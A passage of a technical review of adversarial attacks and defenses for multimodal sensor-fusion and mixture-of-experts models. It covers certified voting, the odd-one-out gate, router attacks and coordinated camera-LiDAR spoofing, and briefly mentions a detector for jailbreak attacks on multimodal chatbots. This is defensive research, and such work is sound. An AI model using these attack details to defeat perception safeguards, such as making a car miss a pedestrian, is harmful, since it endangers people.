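A selection that misses all the changed elements gives the same vote as before the attack. Let q be the probability that a selection misses them all. The attack can then take at most 1 − q of the votes from the leading class and give at most 1 − q to the runner-up. If p₁ and p₂ are the two classes' vote shares, the answer holds, apart from a small rounding correction, when

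p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − q)

As in the simple test for fixed fusion weights, the lead has to cover twice the share that the attacker controls.

Suppose stream i has nᵢ elements, the attacker changes rᵢ of them, and the method keeps kᵢ. The probability that the method keeps none of the changed elements is C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ)/C(nᵢ, kᵢ), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The product of these probabilities over all streams is q.

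One test used RAVDESS, a set of video recordings of actors speaking with different emotions. Each selection kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker changes 8 frames in each stream, a selection includes none of the altered video frames with probability 0.68 and none of the altered audio frames with probability 0.90. This makes q about 0.61, so the leading class must lead by 0.78. At this attack size, MMCert certified a correct answer for more than 40% of the recordings. Randomized ablation, an earlier method that samples from all the streams pooled, certified none.

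MMCert's certified accuracy also fell to zero with 10 changed frames in each stream. The required lead is then 0.927, but the test used only 100 selections per recording. At the confidence level Wang and colleagues chose, even a unanimous vote across 100 selections proves only that the true share is at least 0.915. More selections would give a more precise estimate but take more computing.

The proof depends only on the votes, so it holds however the gate behaves. The RAVDESS model fused its streams with attention, whose weights depend on the input. But the guarantee requires running the model 100 times, and each run uses less than 5% of either stream. It also covers only small parts of a recording, since eight audio frames last less than half a millisecond. If an attacker replaces the whole camera feed, q is zero and the required lead is 2, which no vote can reach.

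The number of elements that the method keeps from a stream acts much like a weight. Keeping 3 video frames instead of 5 raises the chance of avoiding all 8 altered frames from 0.68 to 0.79, but each vote then uses less evidence. A second test involved finding the road in color and depth images. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than color pixels, sampling relatively fewer depth pixels gave better guarantees. When the attacker could change equal numbers, the ratio made little difference. Wang and colleagues recommend sampling less from the stream that is easier to attack, if accuracy on clean data doesn't suffer.

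### Why a moving gate breaks the sensitivity bounds

The bounds of Yang and colleagues and of Gong and colleagues treat the factors or weights as constants, but an attacker can change a learned gate's weights. In the example with factors of 2 and 2, the certified radius for stream 1 is 1.0. An attack of size 0.8 can lower that stream's margin from 2 to −0.4. With fixed factors, the fused margin is still 2 × (−0.4) + 2 × 1 = 1.2, so the answer doesn't change. If the altered input also moves the factors to 3 and 1, the fused margin becomes 3 × (−0.4) + 1 × 1 = −0.2, and the attack succeeds even though it is smaller than the certified radius.

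*CLARGA* (Patapati, 2025) fuses streams with attention and bounds how far the fused features can move when a placeholder replaces a missing stream. The bound is the product of the stream's fusion weight, its encoder's Lipschitz constant and the size of its input. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the gate term from the previous section.

Yang and colleagues' bound also requires separate encoders followed by a linear layer. They extend it to streams that interact by adding a term for how far a change in one stream can move the other's margin. If each unit of change in stream 1 could also lower stream 2's margin by 1, the radius in the example would fall from 6/6 = 1.0 to 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. For a gate, this additional sensitivity would have to include the gate term, which the paper doesn't calculate. When they applied CRMT to a transformer in which both streams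 affect every feature, they left out step 2 because the model didn't meet their assumptions. The improvement was small, from 32.6% to 34.0% under PGD on both streams.

A designer who measures the sensitivity τ only for small changes around an input can't use it to certify large changes, because the encoder may react more strongly further away. A constant that holds everywhere avoids this problem, but for an ordinary network it is usually so large that the certified radius is tiny. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes end-to-end certification of multimodal fusion as still a challenge.

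A cap can repair part of the problem when the model averages class scores from separate encoders. The designer lowers the attacked stream's margin by τ times the attack size, then checks the worst weights that the cap permits. With the same margins and sensitivities as before, and two weights that add up to 1, the certified radii are:

| Gate | Stream 1 attacked | Stream 2 attacked |
|---|---|---|
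| Both weights fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Each weight at most 0.6 | 0.89 | 2.33 |
| No cap | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Without a cap on the weight, each radius falls to the one the attacked stream would have on its own, so the second sensor adds no provable protection. Capping the weight at 0.6 restores much of the protection against small changes.

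## Can the gate itself be trained to resist an attacker?

Caps and sensitivity limits restrict the weights a gate can assign. An unrestricted gate can instead be trained on attacks so that it learns to detect and exclude the attacked stream. Yang and colleagues, who defined the single-source attack, built and tested such a gate in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (CVPR 2021).

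They describe their work as the first empirical study of worst-case attacks on a single stream. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, had already attacked camera-LiDAR detectors one sensor at a time, but those detectors had only two sensors. With three sensors, the clean streams outnumber the attacked one, and the 2021 study examined whether a gate can learn to use that majority.

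### Finding the odd one out

Suppose the camera's features indicate an empty road while the LiDAR's and radar's features indicate a pedestrian. If at most one sensor is under attack, it is probably the camera. Yang and colleagues train a small odd-one-out network to detect this kind of inconsistency. It takes the features z₁ to zₖ from the k encoders and outputs k + 1 probabilities. Output i is the probability that stream i is inconsistent with the others, and the last is the probability that all the streams agree.

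The model also has k + 1 small fusion networks. Network eᵢ combines every stream except stream i, and the last one combines them all. The odd-one-out probabilities o(z)ᵢ serve as the weights:

fused features = Σᵢ o(z)ᵢ · eᵢ(z), for i from 1 to k + 1

This is still a gated sum, but the gate now chooses between combinations of streams instead of weighting each stream directly.

After the attack in the earlier pedestrian example, the camera gives a probability of 0, the LiDAR 0.9 and the radar 0.8. Suppose each fusion network averages the probabilities it receives.

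| Combination | Fused probability | Weight if the gate blames the camera | Weight if the gate blames the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without camera | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Without LiDAR | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Without radar | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Result** | | **0.81** | **0.42** |

The car brakes above 0.5, so it brakes if the gate removes the camera. If the attacker can get the gate to remove the LiDAR, the uncompromised sensor, the car doesn't brake.

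In Yang and colleagues' object detector, the odd-one-out network decides separately at each location in the image, so it can ignore the camera in one part of the scene and still use it elsewhere.

### The training loop

Training starts from an ordinary fusion model that already works on clean data. The encoders stay frozen, and only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers change. For each training example, the procedure is:

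1. Run the clean inputs through the encoders. Add a loss if the odd-one-out network fails to report that all streams agree, and another if the model's final answer is wrong.
2. Attack one stream, using gradients through the whole current model, including the odd-one-out network.
3. Recompute that stream's features. Add a loss if the odd-one-out network fails to identify the attacked stream, and another if the final answer is wrong.
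4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other streams.
5. Update the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers to reduce the total loss.

The loss for the odd-one-out network is

−log o(z)ₖ₊₁ − Σᵢ log o(zᵢ*, z₋ᵢ)ᵢ

where zᵢ* stands for the features of stream i after the attack and z₋ᵢ for the clean features of the other streams. The attack supplies the labels, because the training program knows which stream it has just altered.

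An ordinary gate trained on attacks learns only from the loss on the final answer, so it must learn indirectly that the error came from giving the wrong stream too much weight. The odd-one-out network gets this information directly during training.

Freezing the encoders saves more work in some models than in others. On the driving task, Yang and colleagues trained 6.8 million parameters and kept 201.1 million frozen. On the kitchen video task, the fusion layers were larger than the encoders, with 57.9 million parameters against 30.8 million. The attacks still have to pass gradients through the frozen encoders. With three streams and ten steps per attack, each example requires 30 attack steps.

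### How well it worked

The tests used three datasets with three input streams each. EPIC-Kitchens has 39,596 first-person video clips, and the model names the action in each by choosing one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. Its streams are color images, optical flow and sound. KITTI is a driving dataset, and the model detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. CMU-MOSI has 93 videos of people reviewing films, and the model uses video, audio and text to judge whether each segment is positive or negative.

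The attacker knew every detail of the defense and changed one stream at a time with ten-step PGD. The limit on these changes was 8/256 of the pixel range for EPIC images and 16/256 for each KITTI stream. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence.

Yang and colleagues compared their gate with four other ways of fusing the streams. Concatenation joins the features and passes them to further layers, and mean fusion averages the outputs of three separately trained networks. They trained both of these on clean data only. They trained the other two on attacks. One was a latent ensembling layer, which joins the features and passes them through a linear network. The other was an ordinary gate of the kind Kim and colleagues had used against blanked and damaged images. They also trained an oracle, a two-stream model that never receives the attacked stream. Its results show roughly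 how well a gate could perform if it always dropped the attacked stream.

| Method | EPIC verbs, clean | EPIC verbs, images attacked | KITTI cars, clean | KITTI cars, camera attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 59.0% | 0.1% | 93.5 | 14.3 |
| Mean | 56.8% | 0.3% | 93.6 | 12.6 |
| Latent ensembling, trained on attacks | 61.2% | 22.3% | 71.4 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary gate, trained on attacks | 60.9% | 26.0% | 89.4 | 57.2 |
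| Odd-one-out gate | 61.5% | 48.0% | 90.6 | 85.1 |
| Oracle | – | 55.8% | – | 90.4 |

The KITTI figures are average precision at moderate difficulty. Training on attacks greatly improved the ordinary gate but made the latent ensembling layer worse than concatenation on KITTI cars, so the fusion layer's design matters as well as the training data. The odd-one-out gate closed most of the remaining gap to the oracle.

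Results were similar for the other streams. When the LiDAR depth map was attacked, the car score was 46.5 with the ordinary gate, 87.8 with the odd-one-out gate and 93.2 with the oracle. On EPIC, verb accuracy was 48.5% under an attack on the optical flow, compared with 50.0% for the oracle, and 46.5% under an attack on the sound, compared with 53.9% for the oracle.

The advantage was smaller on CMU-MOSI. With the text under attack, the odd-one-out gate classified 66.1% of segments correctly, the ordinary gate 59.4% and the oracle 69.8%. Guessing would score 50%. Text is the most informative stream in this dataset, so even a perfect gate loses a lot of accuracy when it has to drop text.

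The gate did little harm to performance on clean data. Compared with concatenation, accuracy rose by about two points on EPIC verbs and on CMU-MOSI. On KITTI, scores for the three kinds of object fell by 1.6 to 2.9 points, though this may partly be noise. In *Supplementary Materials*, Yang, Lin and colleagues compare the two models after equal training on KITTI. The car score was 91.3 with the odd-one-out gate and 92.8 without it, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.3 across three splits of the validation data.

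### Why it worked

If the gate works by cross-checking the streams, it should identify the attacked stream most reliably when the streams carry much the same information, and the detection rates fit this. Guessing among the four possible answers would be right 25% of the time.

| Dataset | Clean input | Under attack, by stream |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 66.8% | images 73.4%, flow 88.6%, sound 84.7% |
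| KITTI | 96.2% | camera 93.5%, LiDAR 98.2%, stereo depth 98.0% |
| CMU-MOSI | 94.8% | audio 95.3%, video 91.2%, text 86.4% |

The KITTI streams overlap heavily. A detector with only the camera image scored 92.9 on cars, and one with all three streams scored 93.5. In EPIC, the streams complement each other more. Models using the best single stream identified 19.0% of actions correctly, compared with 25.6% for the best pair and 30.2% for all three. When a clip's sound and picture have little in common, the odd-one-out network can't easily tell whether the clip is unusual but clean or has been attacked.

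The network raised a false alarm on about a third of the clean EPIC clips, yet verb accuracy didn't fall. Dropping one clean stream often does little harm because the other two still contain the answer. A false alarm would do more harm at night, when a car may have only one sensor that detects a pedestrian.

As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the trained odd-one-out network with a random one and kept the rest of the design. Verb accuracy on EPIC fell to 0.0% under every attack, and the car score on KITTI fell to 17.9 with the camera under attack. The leave-one-out design therefore doesn't protect these models unless the gate can identify the attacked stream. On CMU-MOSI, however, the random network did almost as well as the trained one. With the audio under attack, the random network scored 74.5% and the trained one 73.2%. With the text under attack, they scored 63.0% and 66.1%. Most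 of the protection on that dataset must have come from something else, probably training the fusion layers on attacked examples.

They also tried comparing the predictions of single-stream models instead of their features. This worked less well, even though the predictions are already in the same form. On EPIC, the detection rate under an image attack fell from 73.4% to 54.7%, and verb accuracy fell from 48.0% to 38.7%. Predictions from two clean sensors can differ for good reasons, and the features may contain the context that explains the difference.

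### Other ways to attack it

The supplement tests the EPIC model against three more attacks on each stream. These are the verb accuracies with the image stream under attack:

| Attack | Concatenation | Ordinary gate, trained on attacks | Odd-one-out gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the model | 0.1% | 26.0% | 48.0% |
| Computed on a single-stream model | 1.3% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Applied directly to the encoder's features | 0.0% | 18.8% | 53.6% |
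| Aimed at a randomly chosen answer | 15.9% | 35.7% | 45.1% |

In the second row, the attacker computed the altered images on an image-only classifier, without knowledge of the fusion model. This defeated concatenation, but both gates resisted it almost equally well. The difference between the gates appears when the attacker takes the gate into account, so anyone who tested only this attack would conclude that an ordinary gate is sufficient.

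In the full-knowledge attack, PGD raises the loss on the final answer and changes the gate's output only where that helps. An attacker can also target the gate's weights directly. *SoundBreak* (2026) describes an attack on models that combine sound, video and text, in which the attacker alters only the sound to try to maximize the total attention the model gives it. The equivalent attack here would make the odd-one-out network misidentify an unaltered stream as the corrupted one.

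### With only two streams

With only two streams, disagreement alone doesn't show which one has been attacked. A cap is ineffective with two streams for a similar reason. A gate could still learn to recognize signs of an attack within one stream, but an attacker who knows the gate can try to remove them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found that training on attacks can make a two-sensor model less accurate and less robust. They tested camera-LiDAR object detectors that fused the two streams without a gate on 202 scenes from the Waymo driving dataset. When they trained a raw-input fusion model on attacks against the whole camera image, its score on clean data fell from 0.361 to 0.200, and it became less robust to all but the strongest of those attacks. Training on attacks against one sensor also tended to make the models less robust to attacks on the other. Training on attacks against both sensors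 avoided many of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

These models were trained in every layer and without odd-one-out labels, so the results don't show how a two-sensor odd-one-out gate would behave. But they suggest that a designer should attack every stream during training, as Yang and colleagues did.

The two studies had conflicting results on where to fuse. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that joining the camera and LiDAR at the input was usually more robust than joining their features later, at least before training on attacks. Yang and colleagues found the opposite when they treated video frames as separate streams. With one of three frames under attack, a model that joined the frames at the start scored 20.8%, compared with 62.0% for one that processed them separately and averaged the results. The tasks and models are too different to settle the question. An odd-one-out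 gate needs separate encoders in any case, because if the attack spreads to all the features, the gate has no clean ones to compare with the attacked ones.

In *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took another approach to the two-stream problem, using a model that recognizes actions from color video and a person's joint positions. The joint positions withstood attacks better, so the researchers trained the model on attacks to learn how much weight to give each feature. They report a 43.77% improvement over earlier methods against a 20-step PGD attack. The weights are the same for every input after training, so an attacker can't change them, but the model also can't give video less weight when a camera breaks.

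*Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) examines attacks on both streams of an audio-visual model and describes a defense that stores features from clean training videos in a memory bank. For a new input, the model replaces the attacked features with a close match built from a few stored ones, so it doesn't need to choose which stream to trust. But the defense relies on the attack pushing features away from anything in the clean data, and an attacker may be able to imitate the clean features of the wrong class.

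*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) uses much the same leave-one-out design for two sensors. One decoder uses the camera, another uses the LiDAR and a third uses both, and a router chooses between them for each possible object. The router was trained on simulated sensor dropouts, not attacks. A missing sensor is easier to identify than an attacked one because its data is absent, so good results on dropouts don't show that the router would resist an attacker.

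### When several streams are wrong

With three streams, an attacker who controls two can leave the uncompromised one in the minority. For example, if the attacker makes the camera and the LiDAR both report an empty road, the radar may be the only sensor that detects a pedestrian.

More streams help only if the gate can exclude more than one at a time. With five streams, the gate would need 16 fusion networks to cover every attack on up to two of them: one that uses every stream, five that leave out one and ten that leave out two. The training loop would also have to include attacks on each of those pairs. Yang and colleagues mention attacks on several streams as future work, which would require scaling up both the gate and its training.

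The datasets in these experiments contain streams that a single physical change could alter together. The color images and optical flow in EPIC come from the same camera, and KITTI's stereo depth map comes from the car's cameras. The attacker edited one of these streams and left the other clean. If both changed on KITTI, the gate might treat the LiDAR as the corrupted stream.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who makes two sensors agree, which would remove the inconsistency that an odd-one-out gate depends on. They added a picture of a car or pedestrian to each camera image and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan, at the same place 20 to 40 meters ahead. The detector reported the false object in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. This figure doesn't show how much the agreement contributed, since false LiDAR points can sometimes fool a detector by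 themselves. The test also didn't include a gate trained on attacks.

The attacker would have to synchronize an infrared projector with a device that injects LiDAR signals, and keep both aimed correctly while the car moves. A solid object may be simpler to use. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs 3D objects that mislead both camera-only detectors and detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR, using only the detectors' confidence scores as feedback.

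Training can also make the whole model less sensitive without requiring the gate to identify the attacked streams. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* estimates each stream's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. An attack that puts more of its allowed change into the most vulnerable streams does more damage than one that spreads it evenly. The defense trains the model on attacks and penalizes the gradients, mostly in the streams where they are largest. It improved robustness by 12.73%, 22.21% and 11.19% on three datasets. The attacks were limited in size and altered the features instead of the raw inputs.

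### Stronger attacks than those in training

A ten-step attack may miss a weakness that a stronger attack would find. Wang and colleagues note in their MMCert paper that strong adaptive attacks have broken most defenses that lack a proof, with adversarial training an exception. The odd-one-out gate uses adversarial training, which is a point in its favor, but nobody seems to have published an independent test of the gate with stronger attacks.

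The closest evidence comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*. Their model recognizes actions in video with four expert networks and a router that selects one of them. They first trained the whole model on attacks in the usual way, which gave it a clean accuracy of about 50%. They then attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value:

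| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD on the router | 42.2% |
| Stronger attack on the router | 18.1% |
| PGD on the whole model | 22.1% |
| Joint attack on the router and the whole model | 5.0% |

The stronger router attack pushes the router towards the expert it would normally trust least. It also searches for the small input changes that move the router's output most, and adjusts its step size for each video frame. The joint attack does the same while raising the loss on the final answer. Judged by the PGD test alone, the router would have seemed fairly safe.

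They then trained a new model in three stages per pass through the data. The first stage attacks the router and trains it to keep its output stable, the second trains the experts that the attack tends to select, and the third trains the whole model. Accuracy under the joint attack rose to 34.0%, and clean accuracy was 54.3%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that this training didn't use, accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 21.4% after the usual training. The measured ratio of the router's output change to its input change under attack fell from 262 to 0.8, so training on attacks can partly limit sensitivity as a Lipschitz limit does, but without the guarantee.

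The attack method carries over to sensor fusion, but the numbers don't, because this model has only one stream and the training changes the experts as well as the router. A similar test of the odd-one-out gate would try both to make the attacked stream's features as misleading as possible and to make the gate flag an unattacked stream.

A larger attack could also be easier for the gate to detect. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of two vision models to detect an attack on either one. Detection improved as the attack grew from 1/255 to 16/255, because the models disagreed more. The area under the detection curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection, was above 85% for every pair of models. But these attacks targeted one of the models and not the detector, and an attacker who knows about the comparison would try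 to keep the disagreement small.

An attack of a different kind may be harder to detect than a larger one. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, studied attacks that get harmful answers from chatbots that accept text and images. Their detector compares the model's first-word predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together. It measures how much the joint prediction differs from each of the others, how well the separate predictions agree, and whether combining them reduces uncertainty.

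A classifier trained on examples of one attack detected that attack well but did far worse on new ones. A detector trained only on normal inputs generalized much better, with an area under the curve of at least about 0.88, and reduced the success rate of unseen attacks from over 90% to below 15%. A sensor gate could likewise learn what normal agreement between its streams looks like, in addition to training on attacks. But Yeon and colleagues don't treat agreement alone as a sign of safety, because an attacker who manipulates both inputs together can also make them agree closely.

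### No limit on the weights

A gate that passes all these tests can still give an attacked stream any weight. With three streams, three of the four combinations in the model that Yang and colleagues tested include the attacked stream. If the attacker finds an input that makes the gate choose one of these, nothing limits how strongly the fusion network reacts to the attacked features. The accuracy figures measure how often a particular attack failed to find such an input.

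A simpler version of the design, in which each fusion network only averages the class probabilities of its streams, as in the pedestrian example, would limit every stream's weight to 1/(k − 1). Mixing the leave-one-out averages can produce exactly the weights that a cap of 1/(k − 1) allows. With three streams, the limit is 1/2, which is just too high for a cap's guarantee to hold. With four, it is 1/3. If the three honest streams each have a margin above 0.5, the answer holds even when the attacker has complete control of the odd-one-out network, and the gate can still reduce a bad stream's weight to zero.

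## Is a robust gate enough if the encoders stay fragile?

Training a gate on attacks makes its weights harder to move, but an attacker can still change what an encoder reports. In the pedestrian example, the attack did both and lowered the fused probability from 0.88 to 0.13. Suppose the camera's encoder had also had training on attacks, so that the same altered image lowers its output from 0.9 to 0.6 instead of 0. The fused probability is then:

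| | Fragile encoder (outputs 0) | Robust encoder (outputs 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate keeps its weights | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Attacker moves the gate | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The car brakes when the fused probability is above 0.5, so either defense is enough here, but the robust gate alone clears that threshold by very little. If fog lowered the LiDAR's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the fused probability with a robust gate and a fragile encoder would be 0.48, and the car wouldn't brake. With a robust encoder and a fragile gate, the fused probability would be 0.63.

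Most of the evidence on how the gate and the encoders interact comes from image classifiers built as mixtures of experts. Their router corresponds to the gate, and their experts roughly to the encoders.

### Training only the router

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated the two parts most clearly in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*. In their networks, several layers each have a router that picks one expert, a subset of that layer's channels, so the path through the network depends on the image. By default, a layer has two experts that each use half the channels. An attacker can succeed by sending the image down the wrong path or by making the right path produce the wrong answer.

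In a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, freezing the experts and training only the routers on attacks raised robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) from 0% to 37.64%. But an ordinary network the size of a single path, with no routers and all its layers trained on attacks, reached 47.68%.

They then checked whether each attack on the 10,000 test images had changed the path, the answer or both. Some of these shares follow from their figures by subtraction:

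| | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path unchanged | 31.74% | 44.53% | 76.27% |
| Path changed | 5.90% | 17.83% | 23.73% |

The attacks left the routing unchanged in 76.27% of cases, but the model answered wrongly in more than half of those. If the routers had resisted every attack and the experts had been right as often as they were on the unchanged paths, robust accuracy would still have been only about 42%, below that of the small network without routers.

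Next, they trained the experts on attacks too, starting from the network with the robust routers. The network as a whole became more robust, but the routers became easier to attack again. This is probably because each router takes its input from earlier layers, so when training changes the experts in those layers, the router receives features it hasn't learned to handle.

### Training both in turn

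Ordinary adversarial training updates the routers and experts together. Chen and colleagues' alternative, AdvMoE, treats the problem as having two levels. The upper level looks for the experts that give the most robust network, on the assumption that the lower level will adapt the routers to whatever experts it is given. In practice, the training alternates:

1. Keep the experts fixed, compute attacks on a batch of images against the current network, and update the routers.
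2. Keep the routers fixed, compute new attacks on a different batch, and update the experts.
3. Repeat until training ends.

Both steps use the same loss, which adds the error on the clean image to a penalty for how far the attack changes the predicted probabilities. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with every network trained on attacks:

| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
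| Full-size, no routers | 83.0% | 50.1% | 44.7% |
| Small, no routers | 80.2% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Routers and experts trained together | 78.8% | 45.6% | 40.4% |
| AdvMoE | 80.2% | 51.8% | 45.1% |

Alternating the training, rather than training everything together, raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.7 points and also raised clean accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 35.6% to 43.3% and clean accuracy from 55.5% to 59.7%.

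AdvMoE's advantage over a full-size network without routers is much smaller. With a wider network on CIFAR-10, it led by 4.0 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Its main benefit over the full-size network is speed, since the ResNet-18 version needs 72% less computation per image. Training it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also found that the routers became harder to protect when they used ten experts per layer.

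### Evidence that the experts are weaker

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attribute more of the fragility to the experts. Their network has one router and four complete classifiers, and it uses the classifier to which the router gives the highest weight. They computed one attack by raising the loss through the experts while holding the routing weights fixed, and another by changing the routing weights while the experts received the clean image. They then gave each altered image to the whole network.

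A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images scored 92.1% without an attack. Under AutoAttack, it scored 55.2% when the attack targeted the router and 3.0% when it targeted the experts. On TinyImageNet, the scores were 59.0% and 26.1%.

Network design probably explains part of the difference from Chen and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues' router chooses between classifiers that can each do the whole task, so a wrong choice may do little harm. In AdvMoE, a wrong choice in an early layer changes the features that all later layers receive. Both studies indicate that a network with fragile experts remains easy to attack even when its routing is fairly stable.

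Zhang and colleagues' figures also show that an attack can easily understate a model's fragility. An attack on the whole network can use both routes, so it should do at least as much damage as an attack on the experts alone. But when the whole network was attacked, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 52.5% with PGD and 14.3% with AutoAttack. The hard choice of a single expert can make gradient-based attacks less effective, as a cap can, so the best guide to a model's robustness is its lowest accuracy under any attack. Zhang and colleagues also judge single networks this way.

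### Training the next expert in line

When Zhang and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to this network, its clean accuracy once fell by more than 20 points within ten passes through the data. They explain that this training improves the network's overall output but can leave individual experts fragile. If an attack then switches the router to one of those experts, the answer is often wrong.

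Their solution, Robust Training with Experts' Robustification (RT-ER), adds a term for the expert with the second-highest weight:

loss = CE( F(x + δ), y ) + β · KL( f₂(x + δ), f₂(x) )

F is the whole network, f₂ is the second-ranked expert, and δ is the attack. The first term is the ordinary error on the attacked image. The second measures how far the attack changes the second expert's output, and penalizing that change makes the expert more robust before the router uses it. The method worked well at β = 6, but at β = 9 the second term dominated and the network learned nothing, scoring 10% on a ten-class task.

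Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, RT-ER's accuracy was 54.4% and AdvMoE's was 44.2%. Their clean accuracies were 75.9% and 76.8%. The comparison used Zhang and colleagues' type of network rather than the type AdvMoE was designed for. RT-ER strengthened the experts but left the router weaker, a side effect Chen and colleagues had also found. When PGD targeted the router, accuracy was 72.3% after RT-ER, compared with 78.9% after ordinary adversarial training.

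### Recovering clean accuracy with a second network

Both methods left clean accuracy about 15 points below the 92.1% of the undefended network. To recover it, Zhang and colleagues combine a standard network F_S with a robust one, F_R:

F(x) = (1 − α) · F_S(x) + α · F_R(x)

The weights are fixed, and at α = 0.7 the standard network's weight is 0.3. The condition for a cap of 0.3 therefore applies, so the answer does not change as long as the robust network's margin stays above about 0.43.

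Combining two separately trained networks gave 89.8% clean accuracy, but accuracy fell to 14.3% when AutoAttack targeted the standard network, because the robust network's margins were often too small. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the pair together. Each round first updates the robust network with the RT-ER loss, then updates both networks to improve their combined answer on clean images.

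This raised clean accuracy to 92.3%, slightly above the undefended network's. Accuracy was 54.6% when AutoAttack targeted the pair and 45.6% when it targeted the standard network, so 45.6% is the safer estimate. The gain was much smaller on TinyImageNet, where the lowest score rose from 26.9% to 28.8%. The method also requires running two networks for every image.

### Steady routing and robust routing

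*Robustifying Routers Against Input Perturbations for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Vision Transformers* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2025) adds a training loss called Pairwise Router Consistency. The loss encourages the router to send an image patch to the same experts after a natural deformation of the image. With one expert per patch, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 75.9% on ImageNet and from 81.2% to 82.1% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet score was slightly higher than the 75.8% of an ordinary router using two experts per patch.

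Steadier routing therefore doesn't have to lower clean accuracy. But these changes were natural deformations and random noise, not attacks, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that steady routing wouldn't be enough against attacks on the experts. A sensor gate must also still react when a camera breaks.

Even a router trained on attacks may not choose the most robust expert. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced blocks in ResNet networks with layers of experts and trained them on attacks against CIFAR-100 images. Routers often send most inputs to a few experts, so the researchers added a loss to spread inputs more evenly. One common version, the switch loss, failed to do this.

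Pavlitska and colleagues then turned the router off and sent every image to the same expert. On clean images, using the router was usually better than using any single expert. But under attack, some single experts beat the full network in the versions with 4, 16 and 32 experts. The best reached about 25% accuracy, up to 7.5 points more than a network without expert layers. They suggest that these experts became robust because the router had sent them most of the attacked training images.

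A fusion model can't use its most robust encoder for everything, since LiDAR, for example, can't detect the color of a traffic light. The result is still a reason to train every encoder directly on attacked inputs, because an encoder that gets little weight from the gate learns little when trained through it.

### What carries over to separate sensors

In all these networks, every expert receives the same attacked image, so if the attack changes the path, the new expert also has to process altered data. In a fusion model with separate encoders, an attack on the camera doesn't change the LiDAR encoder's output. A gate that excludes the camera therefore removes the attack completely, which a router can't do.

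This is why the 2021 odd-one-out gate could work with frozen, undefended encoders. It is also why the 37.64% that Chen and colleagues measured is not an upper limit for a sensor gate.

The finding that later training can weaken a router is more likely to carry over to an odd-one-out gate. This gate compares the encoders' features, so retraining the encoders changes its inputs. The designer then has to train the gate further and test it again.

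Unlike experts that share an image, which can all learn to recognize the same objects, sensors can't all detect the same things. If a car's camera is the only sensor that can identify an obstacle, excluding it to block an attack also removes the evidence needed to identify the obstacle. A robust gate can't replace a robust encoder in that case, or when there are only two sensors and the gate can't tell which one is under attack.

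### When training one sensor weakens another

Training an encoder on attacks can make a fusion model depend more on its other sensors. Wang and colleagues, who tested camera-LiDAR detectors, call the resulting harm a cross-channel externality.

They adapted YOLOv4, a standard object detector, into early-fusion and late-fusion versions. The late-fusion version is closer to a gated model because it has a separate encoder for each sensor. They trained the detectors on attacks that changed each color value by up to 2 levels out of 255, moved each LiDAR point by up to 0.3 meters, or did both. Some attacks covered the whole input, and others covered only the boxes around cars.

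Training on attacks against the whole image made both versions much less robust to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks usually reduced robustness to image attacks too, but by less. A plausible explanation is that the training makes the model rely more on the sensor that isn't attacked, but it can't be the only one, because performance on clean data also fell sharply.

Late fusion did somewhat better. Training on whole-image attacks made the late-fusion detector more robust to them, but not the early-fusion one. A late-fusion detector trained on LiDAR attacks confined to cars also lost almost none of its robustness to image attacks.

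The table shows mean average precision on clean KITTI data. It includes AVOD, a two-stage detector that the researchers scored only on cars.

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole LiDAR scan | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| LiDAR, cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
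| Both sensors, whole input | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
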